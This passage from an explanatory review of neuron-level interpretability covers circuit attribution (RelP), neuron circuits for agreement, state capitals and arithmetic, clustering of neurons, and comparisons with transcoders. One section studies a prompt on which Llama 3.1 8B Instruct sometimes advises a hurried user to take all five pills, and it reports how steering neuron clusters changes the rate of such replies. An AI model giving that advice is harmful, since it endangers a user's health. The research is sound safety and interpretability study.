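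They measured the model's margin, which is its score for the right verb form minus its score for the wrong one. To test a circuit, they left its units alone, replaced the activations of all other units with their averages over a dataset, and measured the margin again. They also did the reverse and ablated only the circuit. This gives two measures:

faithfulness = (margin with only the circuit intact − margin with everything ablated) / (normal margin − margin with everything ablated)

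completeness = (margin with only the circuit ablated − margin with everything ablated) / (normal margin − margin with everything ablated)

Suppose the normal margin is 5 and ablating everything reduces it to 1. If the circuit alone gives a margin of 4.6, its faithfulness is 3.6 / 4 = 0.9. If ablating the circuit leaves a margin of 1.2, its completeness is 0.2 / 4 = 0.05. A perfect circuit has faithfulness 1 and completeness 0, so low completeness is good, despite the name.

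The second measure is meant to detect backup neurons. If either of two separate groups of neurons could produce the right verb on its own, each group would be faithful, but ablating only one would leave the margin high.

### From integrated gradients to RelP

The team ranked all units by attribution and took the highest-ranked ones as the circuit. They began with integrated gradients, a common attribution method. It resembles the score Dai and colleagues used to find knowledge neurons, but starts from the unit's activation on the partner sentence instead of from zero. If a neuron's activation is 1 on "The parent" and 3 on "The parents", and the gradient of the margin averages 0.2 between those values, its attribution is (3 − 1) × 0.2 = 0.4.

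With this method, using activations instead of MLP outputs reduced circuit size a hundredfold. The activations' attribution scores were more spread out, with more extreme values, so fewer activations were needed to reach the same total effect. The top-scoring activations also came from layers throughout the model, while the top-scoring MLP outputs were concentrated in the last two layers. Neuron circuits were still somewhat larger than SAE feature circuits.

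Replacing integrated gradients with a method called RelP closed the remaining gap. A gradient measures the effect of a tiny change, which can be a poor estimate of what a whole activation contributes. For example, SiLU(−2) is about −0.24, but its slope there is about −0.09. Multiplying the slope by the input gives +0.18, which has the wrong sign.

RelP avoids this by treating the model as linear when it calculates gradients. SiLU(g) equals g × σ(g), where σ(g) = 1 / (1 + e^(−g)), and RelP holds σ(g) fixed at its current value. For g = −2, σ(g) is 0.12, so the contribution is 0.12 × −2 = −0.24, the correct value. RelP also holds the attention weights and each normalisation step's divisor fixed.

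RelP also has to correct for double counting in a gated neuron's product. If g = 2 and u = 3, the activation is 0.88 × 2 × 3 = 5.28. Multiplying each input by its gradient gives 5.28 for g and another 5.28 for u, which together are twice the activation. RelP therefore halves the gradient wherever the model multiplies two such values, which keeps the total attribution the same from layer to layer.

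RelP needs one backward pass through the model, while integrated gradients needed ten in this study. The team used the linear version of the model only to rank the units and tested the resulting circuits on the original model, so a bad approximation would have produced worse circuits without inflating their scores.

### About 200 neurons for subject-verb agreement

With RelP, a circuit of about 200 neurons had nearly perfect faithfulness and completeness. That count treats the same neuron at two token positions as two units, and the model has 458,752 neurons at each position. RelP helped the SAEs on MLP outputs only slightly and the SAEs on the residual stream not at all, so neurons caught up with the SAEs.

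The comparison in Llama used one published set of SAEs, and better SAEs might give smaller circuits. In Gemma 2 2B, however, the team tried SAEs of two widths, and width made little difference. In both Gemma 2 2B and Gemma 2 9B, circuits built from neurons were again far smaller than those built from MLP outputs and close in size to those built from SAE features.

Most real text has no matching partner sentence, so Arora and colleagues repeated the search using only the original sentences, with zero as the starting point for each activation. Neurons still gave smaller circuits than the other units, and RelP still did better than integrated gradients. The result also held when they ablated units by setting them to zero instead of to their averages.

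The connections between neurons were much less sparse. The team started with the 1,000 highest-ranked neurons, which have up to 500,000 possible connections per sentence, and used RelP to estimate the direct effect of each neuron on each later one. They had to keep about 100,000 connections to reach a faithfulness of just over 80%, so a circuit with few neurons can still have too many connections for a readable diagram.

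RelP's advantage may also be specific to small units. On a benchmark that traces circuits through whole MLP layers and attention heads, it had an average error of 0.08, the same as a simpler method based on ordinary gradients.

The 200 neurons control the choice between two forms of a verb, which is much less than everything the model needs to continue the sentence. If the averages come from similar sentences, the ablated neurons still supply information those sentences share, such as that a verb comes next. The margin also compares only "is" and "are", so it could stay the same even if both became very unlikely.

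Templates may also make neurons look better than they are, since a narrow set of inputs can hide superposition, as it could in the toy networks of Elhage and colleagues. The finding that neurons match SAE features is more reliable than the absolute number, because both were tested in the same way.

The team also read the descriptions and top examples of the neurons in a 500-unit circuit for sentences such as "The secretaries near the cars". At "secretaries", the circuit includes neurons from the middle layers that track whether a noun is singular or plural. At "cars", just before the verb, it includes neurons from very late layers that track whether the verb is singular or plural. One of the middle-layer neurons, neuron 4140 of layer 17, responds to plural nouns in several languages. The researchers noticed the plurals in its top examples, but the automatic description of its positive pole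 refers to words for "qualities or categories" and seems to have missed them.

### From Dallas to Austin

Agreement requires only a single choice, so it reveals little about multi-step reasoning. To answer "What is the capital of the state containing Dallas?", the model has to get from Dallas to Texas and then to Austin. Researchers at Anthropic had already traced how a different model answers this question, using cross-layer transcoders, whose features can contribute to the outputs of several later MLP layers. They found groups of features that matched the steps.

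Arora and colleagues looked for the same steps in the neurons of Llama 3.1 8B Instruct, using 50 questions of this kind. They kept each neuron whose attribution was at least 0.5% of the summed scores of the five likeliest next tokens. For the Dallas question, this left 257 neurons. Using the descriptions by Choi and colleagues, they then picked out 23 by hand and sorted them into six groups that matched Anthropic's:

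| Group | Neurons |
|---|---|
| Capital | 6 |
| State | 6 |
| Dallas | 2 |
| Texas | 2 |
| Say a capital | 4 |
| Say Austin | 3 |

The names describe what the neurons do on this question, which can differ from what usually activates them. One of the "Dallas" neurons responds primarily to Houston, and one of the "say Austin" neurons responds to words ending in "un".

To test the groups, the team multiplied each group's activations by a number between −4 and 4. Steering five of the six groups changed the model's top answer in the way their names suggest. For example, when the team suppressed the "Texas" group, the model named the capital of a different state. Steering the "state" group didn't change the top answer. Other neurons may also represent that the question is about a state, or the model may not need this information once it has found Texas.

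This is good evidence that a few neurons correspond to recognisable steps, but weaker evidence that neurons explain the answer. The team knew from Anthropic's study which groups to look for, and chose the steering strength separately for each group. The diagram leaves out the other 234 neurons in the circuit.

The team also excluded 12 neurons that appeared in every circuit at many token positions, because they were always active and seemed to carry no information specific to the task. In another experiment, where the model had to infer a user's gender, six of these neurons each had an average attribution of roughly 6–14%, and none had a description. They may only supply constants that later layers use, but a full account of the model's answer would have to include them.

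One neuron in the "say a capital" group, neuron 8079 of layer 23, had a strong effect by itself. According to its description, it activates negatively on the word "is" in statements about state capitals. The team scaled its activation to between zero and twice its normal value on all 50 questions, and on most of them could flip the top answer from the capital to the state, such as from "Austin" to "Texas".

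Shone and Dunlap found that researchers usually have to change many neurons before a model gets a fact wrong. The two results may be compatible, because a model that answers "Texas" may still store the fact that Austin is the capital but stop before retrieving it.

Some steps have no neuron of their own. In a test with 54 questions about opposites in nine languages, the team found a neuron for "hot" and one for temperature, but none that represented "opposite" across all the questions. The circuits also contain only MLP neurons, and RelP treats the attention weights as fixed, so the circuits don't show why the model moved information from "Dallas" to the end of the question.

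### How neurons add numbers

Arithmetic allows a more thorough test, because researchers can run every problem of a given kind and see exactly when a neuron fires. In *Arithmetic Without Algorithms*, Nikankin, Reusch and colleagues (2024) studied four models, mainly Llama 3 8B. They took a neuron's activation on one problem, such as 226 − 68, replaced it with its activation on another, such as 21 + 17, and measured how the probabilities of the two answers changed. Only about 200 neurons (1.5%) in each middle and late layer had to stay intact for the model to answer correctly.

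Many of these neurons follow simple rules. Neuron 12439 of layer 24 fires on subtraction problems with answers between 150 and 180, and promotes numbers in that range. Suppose another neuron promotes numbers ending in 8, and a third promotes numbers from 140 to 165. The only number all three promote is 158, the correct answer to 226 − 68, although no single neuron has computed it. Nikankin and colleagues call this combination of simple rules a "bag of heuristics".

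The team matched 91% of the 3,200 most important neurons for each operation to at least one such rule. This is a strong result for interpretable neurons because the team selected these neurons for their effect on the answer, not for being easy to interpret. But a neuron counted as a match if its activations overlapped with the rule by more than 60%, and the team wrote the rules after looking at the neurons. A neuron that follows a simple rule on arithmetic may also do something else in ordinary text.

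Feucht, Haklay and colleagues (2026), in *Arithmetic in the Wild*, found a more organised mechanism in Llama 3.1 8B. They asked the model questions such as "What month is six months after August?" The model treats August as 8, adds 6 to get 14, and converts 14 to February in later layers. It does this even though it represents the months in a circle, which it might be expected to count around.

The team tested this by taking the part of the residual stream that holds the answer in a question about months and copying it into an ordinary addition problem. In over 60% of cases, the model then gave the predicted sum, such as 14, or that sum plus 100. The team also ran the test on questions where the model gave the wrong month, such as twenty months after October. In 63% of these tests, the model had still computed the right sum (here 30), so many errors seem to happen when it converts the sum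 back to a month.

Layer 18's contribution to this addition depends mostly on 28 of its 14,336 neurons. Feucht's team found them by looking for output vectors that point largely in the directions that hold the answer. Setting the 28 neurons to zero cut accuracy on addition from 95% to 24%, while setting all the other neurons in the layer to zero cut it only to 86%. Subsets of the 28 also handle months, weekdays and hours. *Large-scale Neuron Community Discovery Reveals Neuron-Sparse Behaviors in Language Models* (2026) recovered 17 of the 28 with gradient attribution alone, so the result doesn't depend entirely on how the team selected them.

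Each of the 28 neurons fires in a pattern that repeats every 2, 5, 10, 20, 50 or 100 numbers as the sum increases. The two neurons whose patterns repeat every 2 numbers track whether the sum is odd or even. Their output vectors promote nearly the same thing, but one neuron's activation is always negative, so their effects are opposite. Removing just these two shifted probability from the right answer to its neighbours, such as from 14 to 13 and 15.

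The gates have a clear function here as well, which is to help combine information about the two numbers. On questions about months, weekdays and hours, the gate value in about 17 of the 28 neurons depends on one number and the linear value depends on the other, and the neuron multiplies the two values. In neuron 8887, for example, the gate value responds to hours that are multiples of five, such as 15:00, and the linear value responds to "in six hours" or "in eleven hours".

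Although these neurons are easy to describe individually, the model relies on their combination to get the sum. Neurons with the same period each add a vector, and the direction of the total encodes the sum's remainder after dividing by that period. For instance, the neurons with a period of 5 together indicate whether the remainder is 0, 1, 2, 3 or 4. Feucht and colleagues could change the model's answers by steering along such directions, but they had to make the changes very large.

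The two accounts of arithmetic may describe different stages. The 28 neurons are in layer 18, while Arora and colleagues, studying addition, found neurons for particular final digits in layers 19 to 31. These later neurons may turn the repeating patterns into specific numbers. However, the studies used different versions of Llama, and Feucht's team didn't study that conversion.

A description based on ordinary text can also badly miss a later neuron's role in a task. The attribution of neuron 10677 in layer 21 separated sums ending in 1 from other sums almost perfectly, but the neuron's description is about the word "and" before lists. As a check against chance patterns, the team looked for neurons that track the remainder after dividing by 3, 7 or 9, which shouldn't matter in base 10, and found none.

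### Grouping and labelling neurons automatically

A circuit of 257 neurons is too large for a person to interpret easily, and picking out 23 by hand invites bias. Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *ADAG*, automated the work:

1. Trace a circuit for each prompt in a dataset with RelP.
2. Record two profiles for each neuron in the circuit. One is how much each earlier token contributed to its activation, and the other is how much the neuron raised or lowered the score of each likely next token.
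3. Group neurons with similar profiles into clusters.
4. Have a language model describe each cluster, and score the descriptions by how well another model can predict the profiles from them.

Two neurons have to match on both profiles to count as similar, so ADAG combines the two similarities with a harmonic mean. If the input profiles have a similarity of 0.9 and the output profiles 0.1, the harmonic mean is 0.18, while an ordinary average would be 0.5. This keeps apart neurons that respond to the same words but have opposite effects.

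The profiles also cover influences that a list of top examples may not show. In a random sample of neurons from Llama 3.1 8B Instruct, the eight preceding tokens were enough to explain the activation well only in the first three layers. In later layers, the activation depended more on tokens further back in the text.

For eight hand-assembled clusters from the Dallas circuit, the pipeline's descriptions of the inputs scored about as well as an expert's (0.77 against 0.78), and its descriptions of the outputs scored better (0.81 against 0.65). But the pipeline used the best of 20 attempts, so the comparison doesn't show that a typical machine-written description is better than an expert's.

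On the capitals questions, ADAG recovered much of the earlier circuit without anyone choosing neurons. It sorted the neurons into 64 clusters, a number the team set by hand. Without ablation, the model answered "Austin" with 96.5% probability. Ablating a cluster labelled "capital city first token" made "Texas" the top answer, at 93.4%. Ablating the "Dallas Texas" cluster lowered "Austin" to 52.7% and raised "Oklahoma" to 22.1%. Ablating most other clusters had little effect.

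The team repeated this in Qwen3 32B and found a cleaner circuit, but one of its labels was clearly too narrow. Ablating a cluster labelled "Sacramento S-capitals" reduced the probability of "Austin" from nearly 100% to 1%.

No single cluster was decisive for addition. ADAG sorted the neurons from 10,000 problems into 256 clusters. Ablating or doubling any one of the clusters involved in 18 + 24 left 42 as the top answer, with a probability of at least 70%. This fits with the results on the 28 neurons. Removing all of them severely impairs addition, but they include several groups with different periods, and removing only the two that track odd and even just makes the answer less precise. A method that ablates one kind of neuron at a time can therefore underestimate how much the model depends on all of them together.

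Arora and colleagues also used ADAG to study why a prompt gets Llama 3.1 8B Instruct to give dangerous medical advice. In the prompt, a user complains about the model's "ridiculous" advice, has five pills left over and is in too much of a hurry to check which one to take. The model sometimes recommends taking all five. They traced circuits for more than 150 variants of the prompt, sorted the neurons into 20 clusters, and steered each cluster while the model wrote 50 replies. Another language model judged 28% of the unsteered replies harmful.

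| Cluster label | Neurons | Harmful replies, cluster ablated | Harmful replies, cluster doubled |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pills safety redirect | 13 | 88% | 20% |
| Ridiculous-to-introductory | 23 | 12% | 90% |
| Medication safety deflection | 23 | 0% | 38% |
| Safety refusal trigger | 22 | 28% | 66% |

The first two clusters are the most informative. One responds to the word "pills" and seems to help the model give a safe answer, while the other responds to "ridiculous" and makes a harmful answer more likely. Variants with stronger attribution to the "pills" cluster had fewer harmful replies, and those with stronger attribution to the "ridiculous" cluster had more. Ablating the "pills" cluster also raised the share of incoherent replies from 5% to 21%, so some of the ablation's effect may come from general damage to the model.

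The other two labels imply the opposite of the effects found. Ablating a cluster labeled "medication safety deflection" should make harmful replies more common, but it eliminated them. Doubling one labeled "safety refusal trigger" should make them rarer, but it more than doubled their share. Anyone who wants to use such a cluster to make a model safer would have to steer it and check the replies before trusting its label.

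## How much small groups of neurons explain

Most circuit studies start with a task that a person has chosen, such as adding two numbers, and then look for the neurons behind it. Researchers tend to choose tasks that they expect to have a simple explanation, so these studies leave open how much of a model's ordinary behavior small groups of neurons account for. In *Large-scale Neuron Community Discovery Reveals Neuron-Sparse Behaviors in Language Models*, Igor Shilov and colleagues at Goodfire and Imperial College London instead looked first for neurons that repeatedly matter together across millions of ordinary texts, and then asked what each group does. They call such a group a neuron community. It consists of the model's own neurons, so nobody has to train a dictionary, but the unit of study is the group rather than the single neuron.

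### Finding groups without choosing a task

The team ran Llama-3.1-8B on 10 million prompts. Half came from educational web pages, a quarter from Wikipedia and a quarter from pages about mathematics. They added about 470,000 prompts of special kinds, such as computer code and quiz questions. The search had four steps:

1. For each prompt, take the token that the model thinks most likely to come next. Multiply each neuron's activation by the gradient of that token's log probability, ignore the sign, and shortlist the five highest-scoring neurons in each layer.
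2. Link two neurons if they appear on the shortlist together far more often than chance would predict.
3. Split the resulting network into groups with the Leiden algorithm, which looks for neurons with strong links to each other and weak links to the rest. Do this at six settings, from coarse to fine, and pool the results.
4. Test each group of up to 128 neurons on new prompts by ablation.

The second step has to correct for neurons that are shortlisted so often that they share prompts with almost every other neuron. If two neurons are each shortlisted on 1% of the 10 million prompts, they would appear together on about 1,000 prompts by chance, with a standard deviation of about 32. The team required a count at least eight standard deviations above chance, or about 1,250 prompts in this example.

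The ablation tests use KL divergence, a measure of how far one probability distribution is from another. Zero means that they are identical. If a model is certain of the next token and an ablation halves that token's probability, the KL divergence is about 0.7. If the probability falls only to 82%, it is about 0.2. Shilov and colleagues used these two values as their thresholds. A group explains a prompt if it passes three tests in the same set of layers:

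| Test | Neurons set to zero in those layers | KL divergence required |
|---|---|---|
| Necessity | The group | At least 0.7 |
| Sufficiency | All except the group and the "always on" neurons | At most 0.2 |
| Layer necessity | All except the "always on" neurons | At least 0.7 |

The last test shows that the model depends on those layers. If it didn't, any group of neurons in them would seem sufficient.

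The "always on" neurons are 17 neurons that were shortlisted on more than 20% of prompts. The team excluded them from the groups but never ablated them in the sufficiency test. Arora and colleagues had left similar neurons out of their circuits. If such neurons supply constants that later layers rely on, setting them to zero would damage almost any prediction. Leaving them on is therefore reasonable, but it means that the test only shows a group to be "sufficient" when these 17 neurons are also active.

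The ablations affect only the chosen layers, and only at the last token of the prompt. The attention blocks, the MLP neurons in other layers and everything the model computed at earlier tokens stay unchanged and still contribute to the prediction. A small group of neurons that passes this test therefore explains only what the chosen layers contribute, which is much less than the whole prediction.

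### Six neurons for "an"

One group makes the model follow "an" with a word that starts with a vowel. It has six neurons, one each in layers 2, 5, 8, 12, 13 and 14. After "Diagnostic services play an", the model's top prediction is "essential", at 75%. Without these neurons, it is "crucial", at 33%. The model still predicts a word that fits the meaning, so the group seems to affect only the grammar.

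The group might have passed the tests only on a few convenient prompts, so the team also drew 8,000 prompts ending in "an", whether or not the group had passed on them. Removing the six neurons gave a median KL divergence of 4.99. If the model had been certain of a token, that divergence would mean the token's probability fell to less than 1%. Removing six random neurons changed almost nothing. When the team instead kept the six neurons, along with four "always on" neurons, and removed the rest of the 86,016 neurons in those layers, the median divergence was only 0.053.

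Oddly, removing the six neurons did more damage than removing nearly everything in their layers, which gave a median of 3.15. This may be because other neurons in these layers promote words like "crucial", and the six normally outweigh them.

The six neurons are also largely interchangeable. On 100 prompts, the team removed the other neurons in the six layers, apart from the "always on" ones, and then tried every combination of the six:

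| Neurons kept from the group | Mean KL divergence |
|---|---|
| All six | 0.06 |
| Any five | 0.06 to 0.07 |
| All except layers 5 and 14 | 0.65 |
| All except layers 5, 12 and 14 | 2.20 |
| Layers 5 and 14 only | 0.07 |
| Layers 5 and 12 only | About 0.2 |
| Layer 14 only | 0.68 |
| None | 4.56 |

The neuron in layer 14 produces most of the group's effect on its own, yet removing it from the full group makes almost no difference. Shilov and colleagues call this "redundant voting". A researcher who ablated the six neurons one at a time would conclude that none of them matters and miss their effect as a group.

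Other groups have less redundancy, such as seven neurons in layers 23 to 27 that help the model copy a name from earlier in the text. In a passage about malware disguised as "Delta.exe", the model predicts "Delta" with near certainty after "should check the", but without the group it predicts "location". On prompts where this group passes, removing one neuron in layer 23 raises the KL divergence from 0.05 to 7.37. So a small effect from ablating one neuron can mean that others substitute for it, while a large effect shows that no others can do so in time.

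### One prompt in ten

The groups explained the contribution of at least one layer on 10.3% of new prompts, at least four layers on 8.7%, and at least twelve on 3.3%. Even groups of at most 16 neurons explained the contribution of at least one layer on 6.7% of new prompts.

Some groups will pass by luck, since the search tries thousands of them on many sets of layers. To measure this, the team shuffled neurons between groups within each layer, keeping each group's size and the layers it spanned. In a smaller search on one million prompts, the real groups covered 9.9% of prompts and the shuffled ones 2.9%. The real groups clearly do better, but nearly a third of their coverage could have nothing to do with which neurons are grouped together. A shuffled group might pass because it happens to contain one neuron that matters a lot by itself, like the one for copying.

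The smaller search also compared ways of shortlisting neurons. Groups chosen by activation size covered only 2.7% of prompts, slightly fewer than the shuffled groups. Weighting the activations by the length of the output vector hardly helped. Using the gradient helped much more, because it measures whether the prediction depends on what a neuron adds. Tigges and colleagues kept the 320 strongest activations in each layer, far more than five, so this doesn't contradict their result. But it suggests that the neurons with the largest activations are often not the ones that determine a particular prediction.

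Coverage of 10.3% is low for anyone who hopes that small groups explain most of what a model does. It isn't an upper limit, though, for several reasons:

- The method examines only the last token. In "2+5=", some neurons may process the 2 and the 5 where they occur, and the search can't connect them with neurons that act at the equals sign.
- At each setting, the Leiden algorithm puts a neuron in only one group, even if the neuron works with several.
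- The search needs to see neurons matter together repeatedly, so it will miss behaviours that are rare in the data.
- The team left out the last two layers, where attribution pointed less clearly to a few neurons.

The layer necessity test also lowers the figure, because it counts a prompt as unexplained if no set of layers is essential to the prediction, even though there may be little to explain in the MLP layers at that token. After "to give you an", for instance, the model predicts "example" with or without the six "an" neurons, presumably because the phrase is so common.

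Running the same search with more settings or more prompts would probably not help much. Using 14 settings of the Leiden algorithm instead of six raised coverage only from 10.28% to 10.37%, and searching ten million prompts did little better than searching one million. If small groups do explain much more, finding them will probably require a different method, such as one that follows neurons across several tokens.

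These figures also don't conflict with the much larger counts from inneratom-ai, who asked how many neurons a model needs across all layers at once to make its whole prediction. The "an" group replaces six of 32 layers at one token, and the model runs normally everywhere else.

### Mostly phrases, formatting and grammar

Shilov and colleagues used a language model to categorize 5,281 groups by function. For each group, they gave it up to 100 prompts, with the predictions before and after ablation. The groups came from the single best setting, which alone reached 5.7% of prompts.

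| Category | Share of explained prompts | Share of groups |
|---|---|---|
| Common phrases | 31.3% | 42.3% |
| Suppressing a particular token | 19.6% | 19.5% |
| Formatting | 19.4% | 9.3% |
| Grammar | 15.3% | 2.9% |
| Completing a word | 6.0% | 8.0% |
| Vocabulary of one topic | 3.0% | 9.0% |
| Retrieval and computation | 2.9% | 3.7% |
| Anything else | 2.5% | 5.3% |

The groups for phrases can be quite specific. One promotes "each" when "each other" is coming, as in "farmers often come together to help each other", but not when "each" has another use. The few groups for grammar each cover a lot of text. One with nine neurons chooses between "is" and "are" after "there", and another detects a plural "s". When the team removed the plural group, the model treated "NGOs" as singular and predicted "leaders" as the next word.

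Retrieval and computation, which includes facts, copying and arithmetic, is the category closest to what people usually mean by knowledge or reasoning. It makes up 2.9% of the explained prompts, or roughly one in 600 of all prompts. The search found a group of eight neurons for addition in layers 18 and 19, and a group of 42 for multiplication. Feucht and colleagues had found their addition neurons in layer 18. The multiplication group also converts units, as when the model continues "112km (" with "68mi". The team acknowledges that the labels may be inaccurate or too broad, so the small differences in the table don't mean much.

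Shilov and colleagues suggest that dedicating neurons to one function uses up capacity, but is worthwhile for frequent computations that must be exact, such as closing a bracket. They didn't test this, and common behaviours are also the easiest for their method to find. *Toy Models of Superposition* predicts something similar, since common concepts had their own neurons in its toy networks while rare ones were mixed together. People on both sides of the dispute could therefore accept these groups as real, though they would disagree about the other 90% of prompts.

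### Output vectors that keep their meaning

Neurons in layers 5, 12 and 14 can replace one another only if their outputs have much the same effect wherever they enter the residual stream. Earlier studies had raised doubts about this because they found that representations seem to change from layer to layer, which Shone and Dunlap list as one of the standard objections to neurons. If each layer used its own coordinates, the same vector could mean "vowel" in layer 5 and something else in layer 14, and researchers would have to translate between layers before comparing two neurons.

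Shone and Dunlap moved neurons' outputs to other layers to test whether their meaning depends on the layer. If a vector normally enters the residual stream at layer 10, and adding it at layer 20 instead has a similar effect, its meaning doesn't depend much on the layer. They found that an output vector keeps roughly the same meaning across most layers, and describe neurons as writing in an "approximately fixed basis".

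This is compatible with the earlier studies. The stream as a whole can change a great deal between layers because the model keeps adding new content to it, while each vector it adds keeps its meaning, just as adding items to a shopping list doesn't change what "milk" means. The words "roughly" and "most" matter, however, because if the exceptions are mainly in the first few layers, where models turn fragments into words, a group that starts in layer 0 would be harder to interpret than the "an" group.

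### Groups that share neurons

The Leiden algorithm assigns each neuron to only one group, which is a poor fit for related concepts because they can share neurons. In *Decomposing MLP Activations into Interpretable Features via Semi-Nonnegative Matrix Factorization*, Shafran, Geiger and Geva (2025) use a method that allows groups to overlap, and find that the groups for different days of the week share a core of neurons. Each day also has its own neurons, which promote or suppress that day. A method that allows no overlap has to put the core neurons in one day's group or in a group separate from the days.

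Their method works within one layer. They record the activations of all its neurons on many tokens and put them in a table A, with a row for each neuron and a column for each token. They then look for two smaller tables whose product is close to A:

A ≈ Z × Y

Each column of Z describes one group by giving each neuron's weight in it. Y lists how strongly each group is present on each token. For example, four neurons might form two groups, Monday = (2, 2, 3, 0) and Friday = (2, 2, 0, 3). The first two neurons are the core that both groups share. If a token's activations are (3, 3, 3, 1.5), they equal 1 × Monday + 0.5 × Friday.

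The entries of Y can't be negative, so groups can be added but not subtracted. This tends to produce groups that correspond to recognisable parts. The entries of Z can be negative, which suits gated neurons, whose activations have both signs. To keep the groups small, the method sets all but the largest entries in each column of Z to zero.

Shafran and colleagues looked for between 100 and 400 groups per layer in Llama 3.1 8B, Gemma 2 2B and GPT-2 small. A language model named each group based on the tokens where the group was strongest, then wrote five sentences that fit the name and five that didn't. For more than three-quarters of the groups, the activations matched the group better on the sentences that fit. This is a weak test, since even a tiny difference in the right direction passes, but the groups did about as well as published SAE features. They did better than SAEs that the team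 trained on the same small dataset, although some of those SAEs trained badly and had many features that never activated.

The groups did best at steering. Amplifying a group while the model continued the words "I think that" moved the text towards the group's concept more effectively than using SAE features. It also worked better than a method that needs labelled examples and subtracts the average activations on texts without a concept from the average on texts with it. The abstract of the version published in July 2026, *Constructing Interpretable Features from Compositional Neuron Groups*, reports the same result. None of these comparisons was with single neurons, so they don't show how much a group adds to its strongest neuron.

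Applying the method again to the groups themselves merges narrow concepts into broader ones, such as JavaScript and Python into programming. Together with the weekday example, this suggests that some neurons represent the general idea and others the details. If so, a person could interpret each neuron separately but would still need the group to get "Monday". But the method would work equally well on neurons that each represent a jumble of concepts, like the three that Gemma 3 4B uses for "red", and Shafran and colleagues start from the view that neurons often represent several concepts. Finding an interpretable group is therefore no evidence that its individual neurons are interpretable.

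### Facts spread over many neurons

The case for single neurons has looked weakest for factual recall. Changing a fact's knowledge neurons often left the model's answer unchanged, and making a model get a fact wrong usually requires changing many neurons. Shone and Dunlap found that the neurons involved generally represent something related to the fact. They conclude that a model recalls a fact through several paths, each of which a person can follow.

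The number of neurons behind an answer is poor evidence against the neuron basis, because an answer can depend on several neurons that are each interpretable. The "an" rule is spread over six neurons in six layers, yet it is one of the best-understood behaviours in the model. Suppose "Austin" leads every other answer by 5 points. In one model, ten neurons contribute 1 point each, and they respond to things like Texas, state capitals and Austin itself. In another, 1,000 neurons contribute 0.01 points each, and their other activations have nothing to do with Texas. In either model, a researcher would have to remove at least half of these neurons to change the answer. But they could read the ten neurons to see where the answer came from, while they would learn nothing from any single one of the 1,000.

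Shone and Dunlap's finding suggests that real models are more like the first case. The strength of the evidence depends on how loosely one uses the word "related", because nearly any neuron about places, names or government has some connection with Austin. A good control would shuffle the facts and the sets of neurons and test whether a judge could match them again.

*Darkness Visible* (2026) reaches the opposite conclusion about one layer of a language model. It names 27 individually readable neurons and attributes their readability to their "routing functions" rather than to storing knowledge. It argues that the other 3,040 or so neurons hold distributed knowledge that "resists per-neuron interpretation", and that SAEs should be most useful for these. The split between grammar and facts in the Goodfire groups looks similar, but the search for those groups was bound to miss most facts because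 any one fact seldom comes up in ordinary text. Unnamed neurons may also turn out to be readable, particularly if someone examines what they add to the residual stream as well as when they fire.

Listing the neurons involved in recalling a fact doesn't explain how the model recalls it, even if every neuron is readable. Neurons for Texas, capitals and Austin could all be active in a sentence saying that Austin is *not* the capital. The model answers "Austin" because the combined output of the earlier neurons activates the later one. The approximately fixed basis helps researchers find such connections. If a Texas neuron's output vector means the same thing ten layers later, they can compare it directly with an Austin neuron's input vectors and see from the weights whether the first neuron should activate the second. This works only when both neurons act on the same token, since otherwise attention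 has to carry the information from one to the other.

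## What learned dictionaries add to the neurons

A model already has neurons, while training a set of transcoders for it takes a lot of computation. That computation is worthwhile only if the transcoders contain something useful that the neurons lack. Shabalin and Piotrowski looked for it by comparing neurons with 13 published transcoders for Gemma, Qwen and Llama models of 1 to 27 billion parameters. They found that many of the features a transcoder uses most are close copies of single neurons. Among the other features, some pick out a concept more precisely than any neuron does, but many may be by-products of how the transcoder was trained.

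### Transcoder features that copy a neuron

Each pole of a gated neuron has an input direction and an output direction, which roughly correspond to a transcoder feature's encoder and decoder vectors. The positive pole has input direction w_gate + w_up and output direction w_out, while the negative pole has input direction w_gate − w_up and output direction −w_out.

Shabalin and Piotrowski call a feature a neuron feature if both of its vectors are close to those of the same neuron. They measure closeness by cosine similarity, which is 1 for vectors that point the same way and 0 for vectors at right angles, and they usually set the threshold at 0.6 or 0.7. Two random directions in Gemma 3 4B typically have a similarity of about 0.02, so a match of 0.7 for both vectors can't be a coincidence. But even at 0.7, only about half of a vector's squared length lies along the neuron's direction, and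 at 0.6 only 36% does. The threshold has some basis in the data, because the neuron features form a distinct cluster in most of the transcoders.

In layer 22 of Gemma 3 4B, a typical neuron feature fires about a third as often as its neuron, so it may be a slightly cleaner version of the neuron that leaves out some of the contexts in which the neuron fires.

### Few features, many activations

Neuron features make up a small share of most dictionaries but a large share of the features active on a given token, because on average they fire more than ten times as often as other features. The table covers one transcoder per Gemma 3 model. The first two percentage columns are for a layer two-thirds of the way up the model, with a threshold of 0.6. The last two are averages over each half of the model, with a stricter threshold of 0.7.

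| Gemma 3 model | Share of dictionary | Share of activations | Activations, first half | Activations, second half |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1B | 5.9% | 57.9% | 27% | 48% |
| 4B | 8.9% | 63.8% | 22% | 53% |
| 12B | 15.6% | 73.7% | 12% | 43% |
| 27B | 37.1% | 82.8% | 22% | 55% |

In the 4B model, neuron features' share of activations rises from near zero in the earliest layers to over 50% around the middle. The pattern is less regular elsewhere. With the stricter threshold, neuron features account for more than half of the activations in the later layers of seven of the 13 transcoders, but only 14% in those of Qwen 3 1.7B, which is less than in its earlier layers. The first column rises because the larger models have more neurons to copy, while all four dictionaries have about 262,000 features.

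Neuron features also appeared in tasks that researchers had already explained. Researchers at Anthropic had found learned features in Claude 3.5 Haiku that track how far along a line the text is, which helps the model predict line breaks. In layer 20 of Gemma 3 4B, seven of the eight clearest features of this kind followed the activity of a single neuron.

The other task was addition in Llama 3.1 8B, where Feucht and colleagues had found 28 important neurons. In one transcoder for those neurons' layer, Shabalin and Piotrowski found 87 features that write in the same directions as the neurons. Ablating all 87 cut accuracy from 94.3% to 30.6%. Of the 87, 63 closely matched a neuron and 24 didn't. Ablating the 24 alone had no noticeable effect, so Shabalin and Piotrowski regard them as artefacts of training. But ablating the 63 alone cut accuracy only to 75.2%, so the 24 seem to matter a great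 deal when the 63 are ablated, much as the neurons for "an" could compensate for one another.

### Does the rest of the dictionary reflect the model?

A transcoder can approximate an MLP layer's outputs without computing them the way the layer does. Suppose a layer computes |x|. A feature that outputs 3 whenever x is close to 3 is nearly right there, but if x rises to 3.1, the layer's output rises and the feature's doesn't. Shabalin and Piotrowski tested for this by measuring the cosine similarity between the Jacobians of the MLP layer and the transcoder. A Jacobian is a matrix that records how much each output changes when each input changes slightly.

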